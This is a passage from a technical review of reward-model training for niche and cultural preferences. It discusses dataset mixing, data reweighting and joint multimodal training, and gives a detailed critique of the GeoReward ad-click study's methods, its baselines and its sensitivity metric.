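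Here $g_i$ is the gradient from dataset $i$, which MORE computes only for the scoring head to save time. Suppose two datasets both push the model one unit towards rewarding accuracy. The first also pushes it three units towards longer answers, and the second one unit towards shorter answers. Weights of 1/4 and 3/4 cancel the pushes on length and keep the push towards accuracy.

The researchers report that, on a mixture of the five datasets, MORE predicted preferences more accurately than other ways of combining the data and gave better-calibrated probabilities. They had cut each training set to 17,106 pairs, so the result doesn't show how MORE performs when a small dataset is mixed with a much larger one. The method's goal is also wrong for a niche model. It is designed to capture what the datasets share, so if a group differs from the majority precisely in liking short answers, MORE tends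 to remove that preference.

In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model first on general preferences and then on customised ones. They had ChatGPT answer 13,000 questions in the role of a practitioner in each of four fields: academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. For each field, they labelled that field's answer as better than the other three and a standard answer. The academic and business labels were therefore reversed whenever an academic answer was compared with a business one. If a developer pooled the data without marking which field each label came from, the model could do no better than give each answer in such a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. It could learn only that role-played answers beat standard ones.

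Cheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on fewer than 200,000 general comparisons, then fine-tuned it on customised ones. They were concerned with interference in the other direction, where fitting a reward model to a field erodes its general accuracy. They found two effective ways to limit this loss: using more varied general data in the first stage, and training the model to reproduce the preferred answers as well as score them.

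In this setup, broad data helped preserve general ability, which is a different benefit from better predicting the niche group's preferences. The customised preferences also came from ChatGPT playing four roles, including an academic and a businessperson, rather than from people in those professions.

### More data without better predictions

Training on a large general dataset can help very little with a specialised target. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with about half a billion parameters on 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Its loss on science, mathematics and coding questions was 0.6631, only slightly below the 0.693 that a model would score by giving every pair a 50% probability.

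In another experiment, Driss and colleagues trained on 45,000 human comparisons and then added 110,000 labelled by Gemini 3 Flash. Training on the larger set worked no better on expert prompts than training on the human comparisons alone. Gemini's labels matched the human ones 68.1% of the time, so many of the added labels contradicted Arena users' preferences. Adding 10,000 comparisons from suspected bots hurt performance when the human set was small.

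These results show that more data can't make up for labels that favor the wrong responses. They don't show that training on the conflicting tastes of two groups of people causes interference, because the added labels came from a language model and from bots. The science and coding test is different because many of its labels depend on which answer is correct, so an Arena user who could check the answers might well agree with those labels.

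### When joint training helped

The best evidence against interference comes from UnifiedReward, a generative reward model for images and video. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained this single model on four tasks: judging generated images, generated videos, answers to questions about images, and answers to questions about videos. They started from LLaVA-OneVision 7B, a language model that accepts images and video, and trained it on about 236,000 examples, some with comparisons and some with scores.

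The researchers compared the joint model with models trained on one task each. Because the joint model takes more training steps, they also trained single-task models for the same number of steps by repeating each task's data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task judged | Starting model | One task | One task, same number of steps | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about images | 29.6 | 47.4 | 49.0 | 66.1 |
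| Answers about videos | 48.2 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 84.0 |
| Generated images | 53.2 | 64.0 | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| Generated videos | 50.2 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 79.3 |

Joint training beat the longer single-task training by 5.9 to 17.1 points. Partial combinations also helped. For example, adding generated-image data to generated-video data raised accuracy on generated videos from 62.4% to 70.7%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the tasks reinforce each other. Matching the number of training steps doesn't fully establish this, because the single-task models saw the same examples repeatedly while the joint model saw new ones. Another of their experiments supports the conclusion better. A joint model trained on only 10,000 examples of each task, 40,000 in all, reached 58.1% on answers about images, while the single-task model, trained on about 50,000 examples of that task, reached 47.4%. At least for that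 task, training on a mix of tasks seems to have helped more than training on a larger number of examples.

They also trained on one task and tested on the other three, much as Zeng and colleagues had done with text. Every score rose above the starting model's. For instance, training only on answers about images raised accuracy on answers about videos from 48.2% to 61.5%. But the starting model scored near or below chance on every task, so its accuracy could not fall much. The result therefore contradicts the Pythia study less than it first appears to.

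Swamping occurred even here. With 10,000 examples of each task, accuracy on generated videos was 71.5%. It fell to 71.0% and then 69.8% when the researchers kept the generated-video data fixed and raised every other task to 20,000 and then 30,000 examples. The other tasks improved by about 3 to 4 points over the same range. Increasing the generated-video data to 30,000 examples as well brought accuracy on generated videos to 72.9%. The 1.7-point drop is small, and there is only one figure per mixture, but it directly measures how accuracy on a task falls when its data stays fixed and the data for other tasks grows.

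We should expect joint training to help in this setup. The input shows whether the model is judging a video or an image, so the model can condition its judgment on the task, and videos and images that match their prompts are good for similar reasons. But the setup doesn't include two cultures that disagree about the same pair, so we can't infer from the gains what would happen if French and Korean shoppers preferred opposite images.

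*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports a milder version of the same result for models that write text rather than judge it. It trained language models to summarise text and had a judge model compare their news summaries with reference summaries. Llama-3.1-8B won 36.1% of comparisons after training on Reddit summaries, 54.9% after training on news summaries, and 57.3% after training on both. For OLMo-3-7B, all three figures were between 38% and 41%. Adding Reddit summaries to the news training data didn't hurt news summarisation for either model, but these figures measure the quality of generated summaries, not how well a reward model predicts choices.

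### Marking cultural content in the training data

None of the experiments above measured interference on preference data from different cultures. Zeng and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both name culture as a source of conflicting preferences, but their results come from other data, so any conclusion about cultural datasets is an inference. *GeoReward*, the study of advertising images for ten markets, left other datasets out of its training (see the next section). To measure the effect directly, researchers would need to keep a culture's preference pairs fixed while adding broad data, as Wang and colleagues did with video.

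In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) worked with cultural material, though they trained language models, not reward models. They used a language model to tag 5.6 million examples from ten datasets by cultural content, subject, task, language and the place the text was about. It marked as cultural 65% of a web-text pretraining collection, 12% of an instruction-following dataset, 18% of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and under 1% of a reasoning dataset. The researchers describe a steady decline in cultural content through the stages of training, but by these figures the preference dataset has a larger cultural share than the instruction dataset.

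If the tags are roughly right, about four in five prompts in a broad preference dataset like UltraFeedback have no explicit cultural content. The share of useful prompts may be lower than the remaining one in five, since the tagger counted a request to translate a passage from Russian to Korean as cultural. People also found the category hard to apply, with agreement among three human annotators ranging from 0.24 to 0.57 across languages on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

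Sahu and colleagues then tested whether the tags could help while keeping the mix of training data the same. They added the tags as markers at the end of each prompt and the start of each answer. They removed all markers from the prompt in half of the examples and dropped about half of each example's markers at random, so that the model would learn to infer missing ones. They trained a model with 3.35 billion parameters on 3.1 million examples in 67 languages, both with and without markers.

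Markers raised accuracy from 65.4% to 73.4% on NormAd, a test of what is socially acceptable in different countries, and from 41.3% to 47.3% on BBQ, a test of social bias. But accuracy on BLEnD, which tests everyday cultural knowledge, fell from 30.0% to 29.0%, and accuracy on mathematics stayed at 55.1%. So the markers may have helped the model apply what it had learned, but they didn't add missing facts.

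The NormAd gain also depends heavily on how the test is run. The headline figure comes from prompts in several languages that ask for an immediate answer. When the researchers asked the model to reason first, markers lowered its accuracy:

| NormAd prompts | Without markers | With markers |
|---|---|---|
| Several languages, immediate answer | 65.4% | 73.4% |
| English, immediate answer | 72.6% | 75.4% |
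| Several languages, reasoning first | 68.6% | 64.7% |
| English, reasoning first | 70.6% | 66.9% |

The gain averages less than one point over the four settings, and each figure comes from a single run. The main comparison also adds all the markers at once, so the cultural markers may not be responsible for the gains.

The other approach was to further train a finished model on only the 15% of examples tagged as cultural. This raised accuracy by 0.2 points on NormAd and lowered it by 5.0 points on mathematics. The two approaches aren't directly comparable, because this one started from a different, better-trained model. Still, the cultural part of a general dataset seems to be a poor substitute for data that people have collected about a culture.

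These markers pose a further difficulty for reward models because they identify the place a text is about, whereas the conflict in pooled preferences depends on who made the choice. If American annotators compare answers about Korean weddings and a developer marks the pairs "Korea", the model will learn to apply American preferences to Korean topics. To condition the model on a group's preferences, the developer needs to know which group each annotator belongs to.

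### Weighting broad data for a niche target

A developer who has no such record, but does have a small set of niche comparisons, can instead give some of the broad comparisons more influence. In the 90/10 example, suppose each niche label counts $k$ times and each majority label counts once. The weighted probability of A is

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.8 + 0.1k\times 0.2}{0.9 + 0.1k},$$

which falls below 0.5 when $k$ is greater than 9. The model then picks B for everyone, including the majority. Weighting therefore produces a separate model for the niche group, while conditioning lets one model serve both.

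Driss and colleagues developed a way to find such weights automatically. They start with equal weights and train a reward model on part of the broad data. They then calculate how the loss on a small target set would have changed if each training example had counted slightly more. Examples that would have lowered this loss get more weight, and the others get less. Training continues with the new weights, and the process repeats over several passes through the data.

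Learned weights lowered the loss on separate test questions from 0.6631 to 0.5572 when the broad data was 155,577 Arena comparisons and the target was 6,796 science, mathematics and coding comparisons. This means the geometric mean of the probability that the model gave to the preferred answer rose from about 51.5% to 57.3%. Weighting also made the Gemini labels useful, as the mixture of human and synthetic comparisons then outperformed the human ones alone.

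Keeping only the most relevant examples worked less well than using learned weights. Driss and colleagues tried three established methods for scoring each example's value to the target. When they kept only the top 10%, the loss rose to between 1.02 and 1.76, far worse than guessing. In one method's selection, people preferred the shorter answer in 80.6% of pairs, compared with 40.3% in the full dataset. The researchers suggest that the model learned to use length as a shortcut. Keeping 90% worked much better, but the best loss, 0.619, was still higher than the 0.578 that learned weights achieved in the same comparison. A later section covers a different technique, filtering by disagreement with a general reward model.

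Starting from 33,000 Arena comparisons, Driss and colleagues varied the number of target-domain pairs available and how they used them. At every number they tested, test loss was lowest when they reserved 250 pairs to guide the weights and added the rest to the training data. Adding all the pairs to the training data did worse, so a small set of niche comparisons may be more useful as a guide than as extra training examples.

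Their mathematical analysis suggests why fine-tuning may not undo the effects of poor broad data. They study linear regression with more features than target examples, where some of the broad labels contain a small systematic error. Training on all the broad data makes the model rely on an irrelevant feature. Fine-tuning can't fully correct this because many different models fit the few target examples equally well, and it ends at one close to where it started. Training on the right subset of broad data avoids this problem. The proof assumes a perfect search over subsets and a simple linear model, so it only illustrates how the problem could arise in a real reward model.

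The weights can overfit too. Driss and colleagues also used 3,000 expert comparisons as a target. With the full Arena dataset, the first few updates to the weights improved the test loss and later ones made it worse, which is unsurprising when 3,000 comparisons have to determine more than 155,000 weights. They also tried calculating each weight from the text of the comparison, using only 4,609 adjustable numbers. On the science and coding target, this version performed about as well as separate weights. It also transferred to new comparisons and to reward models with up to 7 billion parameters, so a developer could save compute by learning the weights on a small model.

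These results are measured in loss, an imperfect guide to pairwise accuracy. If a model's scores are too far apart, halving all of them can reduce the loss without changing which answer wins in any pair. Some of the improvement on science and coding questions could therefore come from better-calibrated confidence.

The method would work for a culture only if some of the labels in the broad data reflect that culture's preferences, though they don't have to come from its members. In the 90/10 example, a fifth of the majority's labels also favour B, and the method could give those more weight. But if the annotators have never compared answers about Korean weddings, or have all chosen by the same foreign custom, reweighting their choices won't teach the model the Korean custom.

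## What happens when a model is fine-tuned only on the niche data?

A developer can avoid interference from broad data by leaving it out. Liu and colleagues did this in *GeoReward*, the study of advertising images for ten markets. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way on about a million labelled pairs, it did worse than chance. They conclude that the model overlooks the name of the country, but several of their own figures don't fit that explanation.

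All four researchers work for the Alibaba division that runs the shopping platform where they collected the data. They disclose this and say the platform will use their method.

### The ten-market dataset

Each example in the Multi-Country Ad Click Preference (MACP) dataset has two advertising images for the same product, the product's title and other details, and a target country. The label marks the image with the higher click-through rate over 30 days, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the platform showed the image.

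The dataset has 823,391 training pairs and 180,550 test pairs, covering about 67,000 products and 250,000 images. The markets are Australia, Brazil, Chile, France, Japan, Korea, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, Spain and the United States. Each market supplies 18,055 test pairs and between 9.3% and 10.6% of the training pairs. The researchers compared product IDs, image fingerprints and text embeddings to keep test products out of the training data.

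They also kept only pairs in which the lower click rate was at least 10% below the higher one. For example, they would keep a pair with rates of 2.0% and 1.7% but drop one with rates of 2.0% and 1.9%.

### What do clicks measure?

A click means that an image caught someone's attention, which isn't the same as liking the image or buying the product. A strange or misleading picture can attract clicks. The two images were also shown to different people, possibly at different times or in different parts of the site.

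Researchers can adjust for some of this. The web appendix to *Targeting and Privacy in Mobile Advertising* describes a model of adverts in phone apps that controls for which adverts were eligible to appear, the user's location, the type of app, the brand of phone and the time to the minute. Liu and colleagues describe no such adjustment for their labels, so some differences between markets may have little to do with taste. For example, the same 30 days can be winter in Chile and summer in France, which matters if one image shows a coat in the snow.

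Click rates are also noisy. Suppose two images have true rates of 2.0% and 1.8%, and the platform shows each of them 1,000 times. They will get about 20 and 18 clicks, each give or take about four. Among such pairs that pass the 10% filter, the label is correct only about two-thirds of the time. With 10,000 showings each, this rises to about 96%.

The filter doesn't solve this problem because it uses the observed gap in click rates, no matter how few showings produced it. At 1,000 showings and a 2% click rate, it would keep about three in four pairs of equally attractive images. Liu and colleagues give no minimum number of showings, so the share of wrong labels is unknown. They report that most of their best model's errors involve nearly identical images. If the click rates of two such images differ by more than 10%, chance is a likely reason.

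Noise also makes countries look more different than they are. If two countries have identical tastes and each label is right two-thirds of the time, their labels will still conflict on 44% of pairs. Liu and colleagues could estimate how noisy the labels are by computing them separately for each half of the 30 days and counting how often the two sets match. Without an estimate like that, we can't tell how close any model comes to the highest accuracy the labels allow.

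### Results with three versions of the same model

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that accepts text and images, in several ways. In the plain version, the model takes the product details, the country and both images as input and learns to output the letter of the better image. A second version also outputs a letter, but its prompt puts the country first and repeats it. A third version uses a classification head to turn the last hidden state into the probability that image A is better. Unlike the scalar models described earlier, this version processes both images together.

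| Version of Qwen2-VL-7B | Accuracy | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the answer | 44.61% | 40.16% (Saudi Arabia) | 49.76% (Spain) |
| Writes the answer, prompt stresses the country | 49.77% | 48.34% (Chile) | 52.10% (United States) |
| Classification head | 55.60% | 50.86% (Spain) | 59.21% (Saudi Arabia) |

Even the best of these is a weak predictor. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a much older technique that needs far less compute, reached 55.39% using words from the title, the country, the product category and the difference between the two images' embeddings. A 7-billion-parameter model with a head beat them by only 0.2 points.

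### Is the country drowned out?

Liu and colleagues call their explanation "contextual variable overestimation". The input contains hundreds of tokens for the images and many more for the product, but only a word or so for the country. They argue that the image and product tokens overwhelm the country's name as the model combines its inputs, so the model gives the same answer for every market.

The 11-point gain from the classification head is hard to reconcile with the idea that the country's influence disappears while the model combines its inputs. The head is a new output layer and leaves the input unchanged, with a single country name among the image and product tokens, so it should not restore an influence that has already disappeared. GeoReward's three added components, which the researchers designed to strengthen that influence, together add only 4.77 points to the head's score.

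The head isn't a more powerful way to choose between two letters, either. To write its answer, the model multiplies the last hidden state $h$ by a vector for each possible token. If we consider only the letters A and B, the probability of A is

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{w_A\cdot h}}{e^{w_A\cdot h}+e^{w_B\cdot h}} = \sigma\big((w_A-w_B)\cdot h\big).$$

The head computes $\sigma(w\cdot h)$, which has the same form. It may be easier to train, since its weights are newly initialized and can have a higher learning rate than the rest of the model. But a large gap between designs this similar suggests a problem with how the researchers trained or scored the answer-writing model.

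Liu and colleagues found more direct evidence inside the network. In the last layer of the model with a head, the country's token received an average attention weight of 0.05. They call this negligible, but it is about 25 times an equal share in a 500-token input, which would be 0.002. They also estimate that the country accounts for 6% of the total gradient, which again seems like a lot for one word. In GeoReward the two figures are 0.08 and 25%. GeoReward therefore gives the country more weight, but these measurements come from the model with a head, so they don't explain why the answer-writing model failed.

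When the researchers then hid the country's name, the accuracy of the model with a head fell from 55.60% to 49.81%, no better than guessing. The model may have depended heavily on the country, contrary to the diagnosis, or it may have done worse because its training data contained no masked names. GeoReward lost less accuracy from the same change, 2.4 or 3.1 points depending on which of the paper's two figures is right.

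Stressing the country in the prompt raised accuracy by about 5 points, as the diagnosis predicts, but only to 49.77%, which is no better than guessing. Elsewhere, the researchers present the same two accuracies as the results of increasing the number of country tokens from one to five, and they conclude from the small gain that the number of tokens isn't the problem. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on one word being outnumbered.

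### Why is the result below chance?

The plain model scored 44.61%, with a reported margin of error of only 0.23 points, so bad luck in the test set can't explain why it did worse than guessing. Ignoring the country can't explain it either if the markets agree on most pairs, because a model that learned only which images attract clicks everywhere would still do better than guessing.

The plain model did worst in almost exactly the countries where the model with a head did best. In all ten countries, the two scores add up to between 99.3% and 100.9%. In Japan, for example, the plain model scored 40.99% and the model with a head 59.10%, for a sum of 100.09%. The sum was 99.37% in Saudi Arabia and 100.62% in Spain.

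This pattern could arise if the researchers' code swapped the letters A and B somewhere between training and scoring. In that case, the plain model chose the better image 55.39% of the time, which happens to equal the decision trees' score, and the head's advantage would shrink from 11 points to 0.2. The plain model and the model with a head still can't be giving the same answers, because reversing the plain model's answers would give it a sensitivity of 31.6%, as explained below, while the model with a head has 36.73%.

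Lopsided labels are another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues balanced the test set across countries and product categories, but they don't report how often A is the right answer. If B were right for 59% of the Japanese pairs, a model that always answered A would score 41% there, and one that always answered B would score 59%. Liu and colleagues' slides call the plain model's result a "severe collapse", and their paper gives always choosing A as an example of such a failure. But the decision trees had the country as an input, so they could have learned to favour B in Japan, and they scored only 56.07% there. Lopsided labels therefore explain the result only if the training labels were less lopsided than the test labels.

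An ordinary training failure is also possible, though it wouldn't obviously produce mirrored scores. Counting the A labels and how often each model answers A would resolve most of this uncertainty. Until someone does, the results are poor evidence that classification heads are better than written answers, despite the 11-point gain, or that plain fine-tuning on niche data fails in general, despite the 44.61%. In the cultural-image study by Chang and Chen, fine-tuning with a new head and the standard loss reached 81.1%, though on a different task with very different labels.

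### The missing test of UnifiedReward

The study's comparison with a general-purpose reward model is weaker than it first appears. The obvious model to compare against is UnifiedReward, which Wang and colleagues trained jointly on image and video preferences. The main comparison represents it with the result for the plain Qwen2-VL-7B trained on the advertising data, which was 44.61%.

Liu and colleagues reason that UnifiedReward is essentially an ordinary model fine-tuned on many general preference datasets, with no change to its architecture. To prevent "undesirable interactions" between those datasets and their own advertising data, they "reproduce" UnifiedReward by fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-7B on the advertising data alone, and they treat the result as equivalent.

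The substitute answers the same way as UnifiedReward, but it starts from a different base model and wasn't trained on the broad data that makes UnifiedReward general-purpose. So the comparison can't show whether broad preferences transfer, only how one training recipe performs on niche data.

The other results on the advertising data don't fill the gap. The full list of baselines has eleven rows: the decision trees, a logistic regression, four versions of Qwen2-VL-7B, and GeoReward with four of its variants. The researchers don't report results for UnifiedReward, either as released or after further training on the advertising data, or for the original Qwen2-VL-7B without fine-tuning. The study therefore didn't measure how well a general reward model transfers to the ten markets, or the interference that it set out to avoid.

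The researchers could have measured transfer just by running the released model on the 180,550 test pairs. To find out whether the general data helps or hurts, they could have trained one copy of a base model on UnifiedReward's data, then fine-tuned both that copy and an untouched one on the advertising pairs and compared the results.

A test today could use newer models than the 2025 original of UnifiedReward. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists several collections of UnifiedReward models, some built on newer versions of Qwen. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) describes a successor in sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters.

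The substitution also affects how large GeoReward's advantage looks. Its headline improvement of more than 15.75 points is measured against the row that stands for UnifiedReward. That row is the worst of the eleven and may result from a scoring error.

### What sensitivity measures

Accuracy can hide a model's failure to adjust its predictions to the country, so the researchers also report a measure they call sensitivity. For each product, this is the share of country pairs where the model's predictions for both countries are right. With ten countries, each product gives 45 pairs.

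Despite its name, the measure doesn't require the model to respond to the country. If French and Korean shoppers both prefer image A, a model that ignores the country and always chooses A passes. We can work out how much credit such a model gets. Let $a$ be accuracy, $S$ sensitivity, and $x$ the share of country pairs on which exactly one prediction is right. If every product appears in every country, then

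$$a = S + \frac{x}{2},$$

because accuracy gives full credit when both predictions are right and half credit when one is. For a model that can't see the country, exactly one prediction is right whenever the two countries' labels differ, and only then. So for this kind of model, $x$ is simply the share of country pairs with conflicting labels.

The test set seems to meet the condition, since every country has the same number of pairs in each product category, such as 2,407 for watches and bags. The model with a head and the country name hidden had 49.81% accuracy and 31.48% sensitivity. That makes $x$ about 37%, so the labels apparently conflict on about that share of country pairs. Some of this conflict will be noise in the click rates.

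Given this figure, a model with 55.60% accuracy that ignored the country completely would have a sensitivity of about 37.3%. The model with a head, which has that accuracy, has a sensitivity of 36.73%. At the full GeoReward's accuracy of 60.37%, a model that ignored the country would have a sensitivity of about 42.0%, and GeoReward has 40.84%. The rise in sensitivity is about what we'd expect from the rise in accuracy, so it isn't evidence that GeoReward has learned the differences between markets.

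The same calculation casts doubt on the claim that the plain model gives the same answer everywhere. The model's 44.61% accuracy and 20.82% sensitivity give an $x$ of about 48%. If the labels conflict on only 37% of country pairs, the model must have changed its answer between some countries whose labels agree.

A model could also beat every result in the study without knowing the country. Since 37% of country pairs conflict, the best single answer for each product, chosen with hindsight, would match between 67% and 79% of the labels. Some of those matches would come from noise that no model could predict, but the limit for a model that ignores the country still seems to be well above 55.60%. Much of the difficulty is therefore probably in predicting clicks at all.

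Sensitivity also has a minimum. A country pair fails only if at least one of its two predictions is wrong. Each prediction is wrong with probability $1-a$ on average, so at most $2(1-a)$ of the pairs can fail, and

$$S \ge 1 - 2(1-a) = 2a - 1.$$

At 80% accuracy, for example, sensitivity can't be below 60%. With ten countries, the minimum is higher than $2a-1$ when accuracy is near 50%. If a model is right in five of the ten countries for every product, it passes 10 of the 45 pairs, or 22%, even though $2a-1$ is zero.

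Five of the eleven baseline rows have a sensitivity below this ten-country minimum. One is the version whose prompt stresses the country, which has a reported sensitivity of 14.39%, although its accuracy implies at least 22%. GeoReward with the country hidden has a reported sensitivity of 12.26%, although its minimum is about 31%. Liu and colleagues treat the drop from 40.84% to 12.26% as their main proof that GeoReward relies on the country. Under their stated definition of sensitivity, the 12.26% figure can't be right unless many products are missing from some countries.

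Accuracy on only the country pairs with conflicting labels would be a better measure, since a model that ignores the country would score exactly 50%.

### The one test that uses UnifiedReward

Liu and colleagues did fine-tune a model called UnifiedReward in a separate experiment, unrelated to countries. They tested whether models also overlook other short but decisive words. They kept the two images and the caption the same and changed only the word for the quality that the model should judge: semantic consistency (whether the image fits its caption), aesthetics or authenticity.

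The data comes from UnifiedReward-Think, a version of UnifiedReward that reasons at length before choosing. In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an assessment of each image pair and kept only the ones that reached the correct overall choice. The separate verdicts on each quality therefore probably come from GPT-4o. If so, this experiment tests how well a model can learn another model's distinctions, not the preferences of a group of people.

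After conversion, the dataset had 12,811 training examples and 5,517 test examples. The researchers compared UnifiedReward, fine-tuned on the training examples, with a version of GeoReward adapted to the task:

| Model | Accuracy | Semantic consistency | Aesthetics | Authenticity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned UnifiedReward | 62.7% | 63.5% | 61.4% | 63.2% | 1.9% |
| Adapted GeoReward | 67.9% | 65.6% | 67.8% | 70.4% | 24.0% |

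The 5.2-point difference in accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of GeoReward's components, because GeoReward also has a classification head, which by itself appeared to add 11 points on the advertising data. The comparison would be fairer if UnifiedReward had a head too. It's also unclear which weights the researchers started from, since they use the name UnifiedReward elsewhere for a fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B. They report no result for UnifiedReward before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from this comparison how well its general training transfers.

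The sensitivities are again too low for the stated definition. If each image pair appears under all three qualities, 62.7% accuracy requires a sensitivity of at least 25%, and 67.9% requires at least 36%. The test set fits that assumption, since 5,517 is three times 1,839 and overall accuracy equals the simple average of the three columns. The printed formula mistakenly sums the denominator over examples instead of items. Correcting this would triple both sensitivities, but GeoReward's would then be 72%, which is impossible because sensitivity can't exceed accuracy.

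A plausible explanation is that the researchers counted only cases where the right answer differs between two qualities, though they can't have done this throughout. A model that ignored the quality would score zero under this definition, so the model with a head and a hidden country name would have scored zero too, but its reported sensitivity is 31.48%. If the definition does apply to the fine-tuned UnifiedReward, its 1.9% would mean that it almost never changed its choice correctly when the quality changed. That would be better evidence for the researchers' diagnosis than anything in the advertising results.

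## Do adapters, retrieval and a changed loss beat plain fine-tuning?

In GeoReward, Liu and colleagues add three components to the version of Qwen2-VL-7B with a classification head. An adapter changes how images are encoded depending on the country, a retrieval step looks up how similar products fared there, and an extra loss term penalises certain errors. Together they raise accuracy on the ten-market advertising data from 55.60% to 60.37%.

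This gain of 4.8 points is the better measure of the components, because the headline gain of 15.75 points also includes about 11 points from replacing written answers with a head. Those 11 points may reflect a scoring error. In their slides, Liu and colleagues call the 15.75 a "relative gain", but it is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, GeoReward's accuracy is 35% higher than the plain model's and 8.6% higher than that of the model with a head.

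### An adapter that rescales the image features

The low-rank adapters described earlier change a model's weight matrices. GeoReward's adapter, which Liu and colleagues call context-guided visual modulation, instead changes the visual features, which are the vectors that represent small patches of the two images in the language model's input. The researchers fine-tune the language model at the same time, so the adapter supplements ordinary fine-tuning.

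The model first averages the embeddings of the tokens in the country's name, which gives one vector $c$ of length $d$. A small two-layer network then turns $c$ into two vectors of the same length, a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$:

$$[\gamma, \beta] = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 c + b_1) + b_2.$$

Every patch vector $v$ becomes

$$\tilde v = \gamma \odot v + \beta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. Suppose one element of $v$ is high when the background is plain. A large $\gamma$ at that position for Korea would make a plain background count for more, and a $\gamma$ near zero for France would hide it. Real features are rarely this tidy, but training can look for whatever combination helps.

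Both images in a pair get the same scale and shift. This still affects the comparison because scaling multiplies the difference between the two images, whereas a constant bonus for Korean users would cancel out.

Perez, Strub and colleagues proposed this as a general method in *FiLM* (2017) and used it to answer questions about pictures, where one network has to extract different information from the same picture depending on the question. On CLEVR, a test of visual reasoning, it halved the error of the best previous system. *Visual Reasoning with Multi-hop Feature Modulation* (2018) traces the idea back to image stylisation and notes that the method can amplify, shrink, remove or reverse a whole feature with only two numbers. Advertising is a harder case for it than CLEVR because the country only shifts the odds of a click, whereas a CLEVR question determines the right answer.

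GeoReward's version is large for what it does. $W_1$ has $d/2 \times d$ weights and $W_2$ has $2d \times d/2$, for a total of $1.5d^2$, or about 19 million with Qwen2-VL-7B's hidden size of 3,584. But the network only receives ten different inputs, one for each country, so a scale vector and a shift vector for each country, 71,680 numbers in all, could replace it. Computing these vectors from the country's name would be useful if the network could extrapolate to a new country, but that seems a lot to learn from ten names, and Liu and colleagues don't test it. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026), which conditions image features on a vector of preference weights, uses a single linear layer. With a ten-entry vector and the same feature size, that layer would have about 79,000 weights.

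The adapter's starting values could matter more than its size. If $\gamma$ is near zero when training begins, the adapter removes most of the visual information that the pretrained model relies on. Starting $\gamma$ at one would avoid this. Liu and colleagues list a learning rate for the adapter but no starting values.

### Looking up similar products in the same country

The retrieval step brings in click records of other products in the target country as evidence from outside the model. For example, the pair might show two photos of a watch for the Japanese market.

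1. The system compares the watch's description with those of all Japanese training items. It drops any with a similarity of 0.7 or more and keeps the 127 closest of the rest.
2. Among the images of those items, it finds the 39 most similar to photo A and the 39 most similar to photo B, with the same limit on similarity.
3. It compares the click rate of A's closest match with that of B's closest match, then moves on to the second closest, and so on down the two lists. The first comparison counts 38 times, the next 37 times, and the last not at all.
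4. It suggests the photo whose matches won more of the weighted vote.

If $A_i$ is the $i$-th closest match to photo A, its share of the vote is

$$S_A = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{39} (39-i)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{CTR}(A_i) \ge \text{CTR}(B_i)]}{\sum_{i=1}^{39} (39-i)},$$

and the system suggests A when $S_A$ is above one half. Developers can run the lookup in advance, or live at a cost of 76 milliseconds per pair.

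The similarity limit prevents retrieval from returning a training pair's own product, which would reveal the answer. But it also removes the closest matches among other products, which are probably the most informative.

A bigger weakness is that the vote compares click rates of different products. If A's match is a cheap, popular watch and B's is an expensive one, A wins that comparison because of the price. Comparing each match only with other images of its own product would remove this problem.

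The vote is also biased towards A, because ties count as points for A under the $\ge$ sign. Click rates tie when both lists have the same image in the same place, and two photos of the same watch will often resemble the same images.

To use the suggestion, GeoReward takes the text embedding $e$ of the suggested letter and adds it to the last hidden state $h$ just before the head. The head is linear, so

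$$w\cdot(h+e) = w\cdot h + w\cdot e.$$

Since $e$ can only be the embedding of "A" or of "B", retrieval adds one of two fixed numbers to the score, so a vote of 51 to 49 has the same effect as a vote of 95 to 5.

Liu and colleagues tried other ways of passing on the suggestion. Writing it into the prompt lowered accuracy to 54.58%, a point below the model with no retrieval. Adding the embedding unchanged gave 55.69%, and stretching it to the length of the hidden state gave 56.97%. That last figure should equal the average of the ten country accuracies, because every country has the same number of test pairs, but the average is 56.16%. The main ablation lists 56.01% for retrieval alone, without specifying which version was used.

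### Is the retrieved answer right 83% of the time?

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.67 between the suggested answers and the correct ones. They call this moderate, enough to guide the model without dominating it. If A and B are each correct half of the time and each suggested half of the time, the correlation is $2a-1$, where $a$ is the share of suggestions that are correct. A correlation of 0.67 would then mean that about 83.5% of the suggestions are correct. Even with unbalanced labels or suggestions, the share would be at least 80%.

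If the correlation of 0.67 held on the test pairs, a system that ignored both images and copied the suggestion would beat the full GeoReward by about 20 points. The head could easily learn to do this by giving $w\cdot e$ a large enough weight. But adding retrieval alone raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. So the 0.67 almost certainly doesn't describe the test pairs, unless there is a fault in how GeoReward uses the suggestions. If the suggestions were 56% accurate, the correlation would be only 0.12.

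The paper doesn't explain the gap or identify the data used to calculate the correlation. The researchers may have used training pairs, with some of the right answers leaking past the similarity limit. In that case the model would have learned to rely on retrieved answers that are much less accurate at test time, which would fit the tiny gain. Or they may have correlated something else, such as averages over many pairs. Scoring the retrieved answers alone on the 180,550 test pairs would settle this.

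### A penalty on the length of hidden states

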